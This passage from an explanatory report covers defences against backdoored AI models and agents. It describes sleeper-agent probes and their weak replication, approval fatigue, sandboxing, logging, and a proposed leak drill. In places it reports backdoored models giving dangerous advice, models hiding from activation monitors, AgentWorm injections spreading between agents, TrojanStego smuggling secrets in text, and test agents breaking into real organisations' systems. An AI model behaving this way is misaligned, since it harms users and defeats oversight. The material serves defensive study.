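The direction comes from a contrast pair, two short texts that differ only in their last word. One pair asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers run both texts through the backdoored model, record the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtract:

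u = h("no") − h("yes")

With several pairs, u is the difference between the averages. For a new prompt x, the probe's score is:

score(x) = u · h(x)

A high score means the activations lean towards those for the worrying answer. The calculation needs only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code, so a defender can build the probe without knowing the backdoor.

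This one pair distinguished the coding requests that would trigger insecure code from the other requests with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tested. It did not distinguish the requests on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions derived from questions with one plainly false answer but no particular link to safety reached up to 0.987. The difference between triggered and untriggered coding requests was so large in the middle layers that even poorly chosen directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the test models may be too simple. Training on many examples in which a single cue determines the response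 may give the model an unusually strong internal signal for that cue, and dangerous behaviour that arose in some other way might not produce such a signal.

A replication on other models did much worse. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built the same kind of probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. They tested it on backdoored Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. The average for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. The results also varied with what the backdoor did:

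| What the backdoor did | Average ROC-AUC over six models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Gave unsafe advice for one country | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.82 |
| Refused harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Repeated a fixed sentence | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Withheld help unless given a password | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| Misjudged whether a text was positive | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.57 |

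A score far below 0.5 means that the probe mostly scored triggered prompts lower than clean ones. The probe would then work if the defender reversed it, but a defender who has never seen the trigger wouldn't know to do that.

If a probe's scores for triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.993 means it can catch 90 per cent of triggered prompts while flagging 1.4 per cent of clean ones. At 0.64, it would have to flag 78 per cent of clean prompts to catch as many. Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with a classifier that they trained on the internal features of one known backdoor and applied to others. Its best average for any model was 0.81, which would still mean flagging about half of clean prompts to catch 90 per cent of triggered ones.

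The replication shows that an operator can't assume 99 per cent accuracy on an unfamiliar model. It doesn't show that Anthropic's measurements were wrong, because it used different models, questions and backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work in which models learned to hide from activation monitors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe doesn't uncover the mechanism behind the behaviour. Even a correct alarm therefore gives the operator little information to act on. The steering study described earlier also found that a direction that detects a backdoor may not switch it off.

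### Approval, logs and what they cost

Zeng and colleagues advise companies and individual users to limit an agent's access, log its commands, file changes and network calls, and have a person approve each command, file change or data transfer beforehand.

Approval works less well the more often people have to give it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests multiplied. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't itself a problem, but people who get used to clicking "yes" may approve a harmful one too. Reading the requests also takes time. If an assistant makes 300 a day and each takes ten seconds to read, the developer spends 50 minutes a day on them.

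A sandbox can reduce this burden. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes letting the agent work freely within set boundaries, so fewer requests need approval. A company could then require approval only for actions that cross a boundary, such as contacting a new address or changing a live system. The upload in SilentCall would stand out as a request to contact an unknown address, whereas without a sandbox it might be one of dozens of commands awaiting approval.

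A boundary that exists only in the prompt is much weaker than one enforced by a sandbox. Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentWorm, in which a message made an agent store hostile instructions in its startup file and pass them on to other agents. The most specific warning in the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent, but isolating the agent in a sandbox stopped the full chain every time. Few people seem to use this protection, as none of the 82 public configurations that the AgentWorm researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

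Companies can also misconfigure a boundary. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic ran security tests in which the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. In six of 141,006 test runs, models broke into real organisations' systems, with no backdoor involved. Anthropic found these runs only when it later reviewed its records, and two of the organisations it contacted had not noticed the break-ins.

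Logs therefore help only if somebody reads them. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions over five days. If a key leaks, a log can show which key to cancel, but it can't undo the leak. The log has to record the commands themselves, because an agent like the one in SilentCall doesn't mention the upload in its replies. The company should also store the log where the agent can't edit it and restrict who can read it, since logged commands may contain passwords or customer data.

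### When a person carries out the payload

None of these limits stops a model from giving a harmful answer to someone who acts on it. Even in the strictest sandbox, a coding assistant can return a patch with a security flaw. If a developer accepts the patch, the flawed code runs on the company's live system, with permissions the assistant never had.

Such a flaw can be hard to see. Anthropic's 2024 post compares secure and insecure versions of a function that saves a user's message in a database. The two look much alike, and a reviewer needs to know about a particular kind of database attack to spot the difference. A monitor that checks commands would detect only an ordinary file edit.

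A model can also do harm through advice alone, without using any files. In one example from Mahmoud and colleagues, a parent in Singapore asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the backdoored model recommends vinegar, which could make the injury worse. Slanted answers, like those from Yan and colleagues' Biden model, are even harder to catch.

Ordinary text can also carry stolen information past a network block. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text and a receiver recovered them with 87 per cent accuracy. The method is slow, since a 256-bit key would take at least eight messages. It works only if the model can read the secret and the company sends or publishes the text where the attacker can see it. A company can still prevent this kind of leak by keeping secrets out of the model's reach.

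Restriction can therefore replace an audit for damage that requires an action the company controls, such as deleting a backup or sending out a key. For code, advice and factual answers, the company has to check the content. It can run security tests on every patch, have a developer review each one, and compare important claims with an independent source. But these checks take time, and if the company has to check everything, the model may save it little work.

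### Drills with fake keys

The public record can't show how well restrictions contain a real backdoor, because Matsuoka's review found no confirmed case of one in a released model. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents tested only the boundaries around agents with no known backdoor.

Companies could produce better evidence by testing their own defences. With their consent, an organiser would swap the model in some of their agents for a copy with a harmless backdoor, without telling the staff who use those agents. When triggered, the copy would look for a fake key and try to send it to an address the organiser controls. One group of companies would rely on approval, another on a monitor like the one for SilentCall, and a third on a sandbox with no real credentials and a short list of permitted addresses. The organiser would count how many fake keys leaked and how long each company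 took to notice.

By the 3/n rule, testers would need to find no leaks in about 300 separately configured systems to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Repeated attempts on a few systems would not be enough, because attempts within one company share the same settings and would tend to succeed or fail together.

Some of the copies should leave a small flaw in a patch or a wrong figure in a summary. The organiser would count how many of these mistakes staff accepted, then remove them before they did harm. The sandbox would probably make no difference here, so this part of the drill would measure how well people check the model's work.

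The drill should last at least six months, because restrictions tend to loosen as developers ask for exceptions. The organiser would record each exception and each task that the assistant couldn't finish without one. If most companies had reopened the network by the end, a low leak rate from the first month would be weak evidence of how they use the model in practice.
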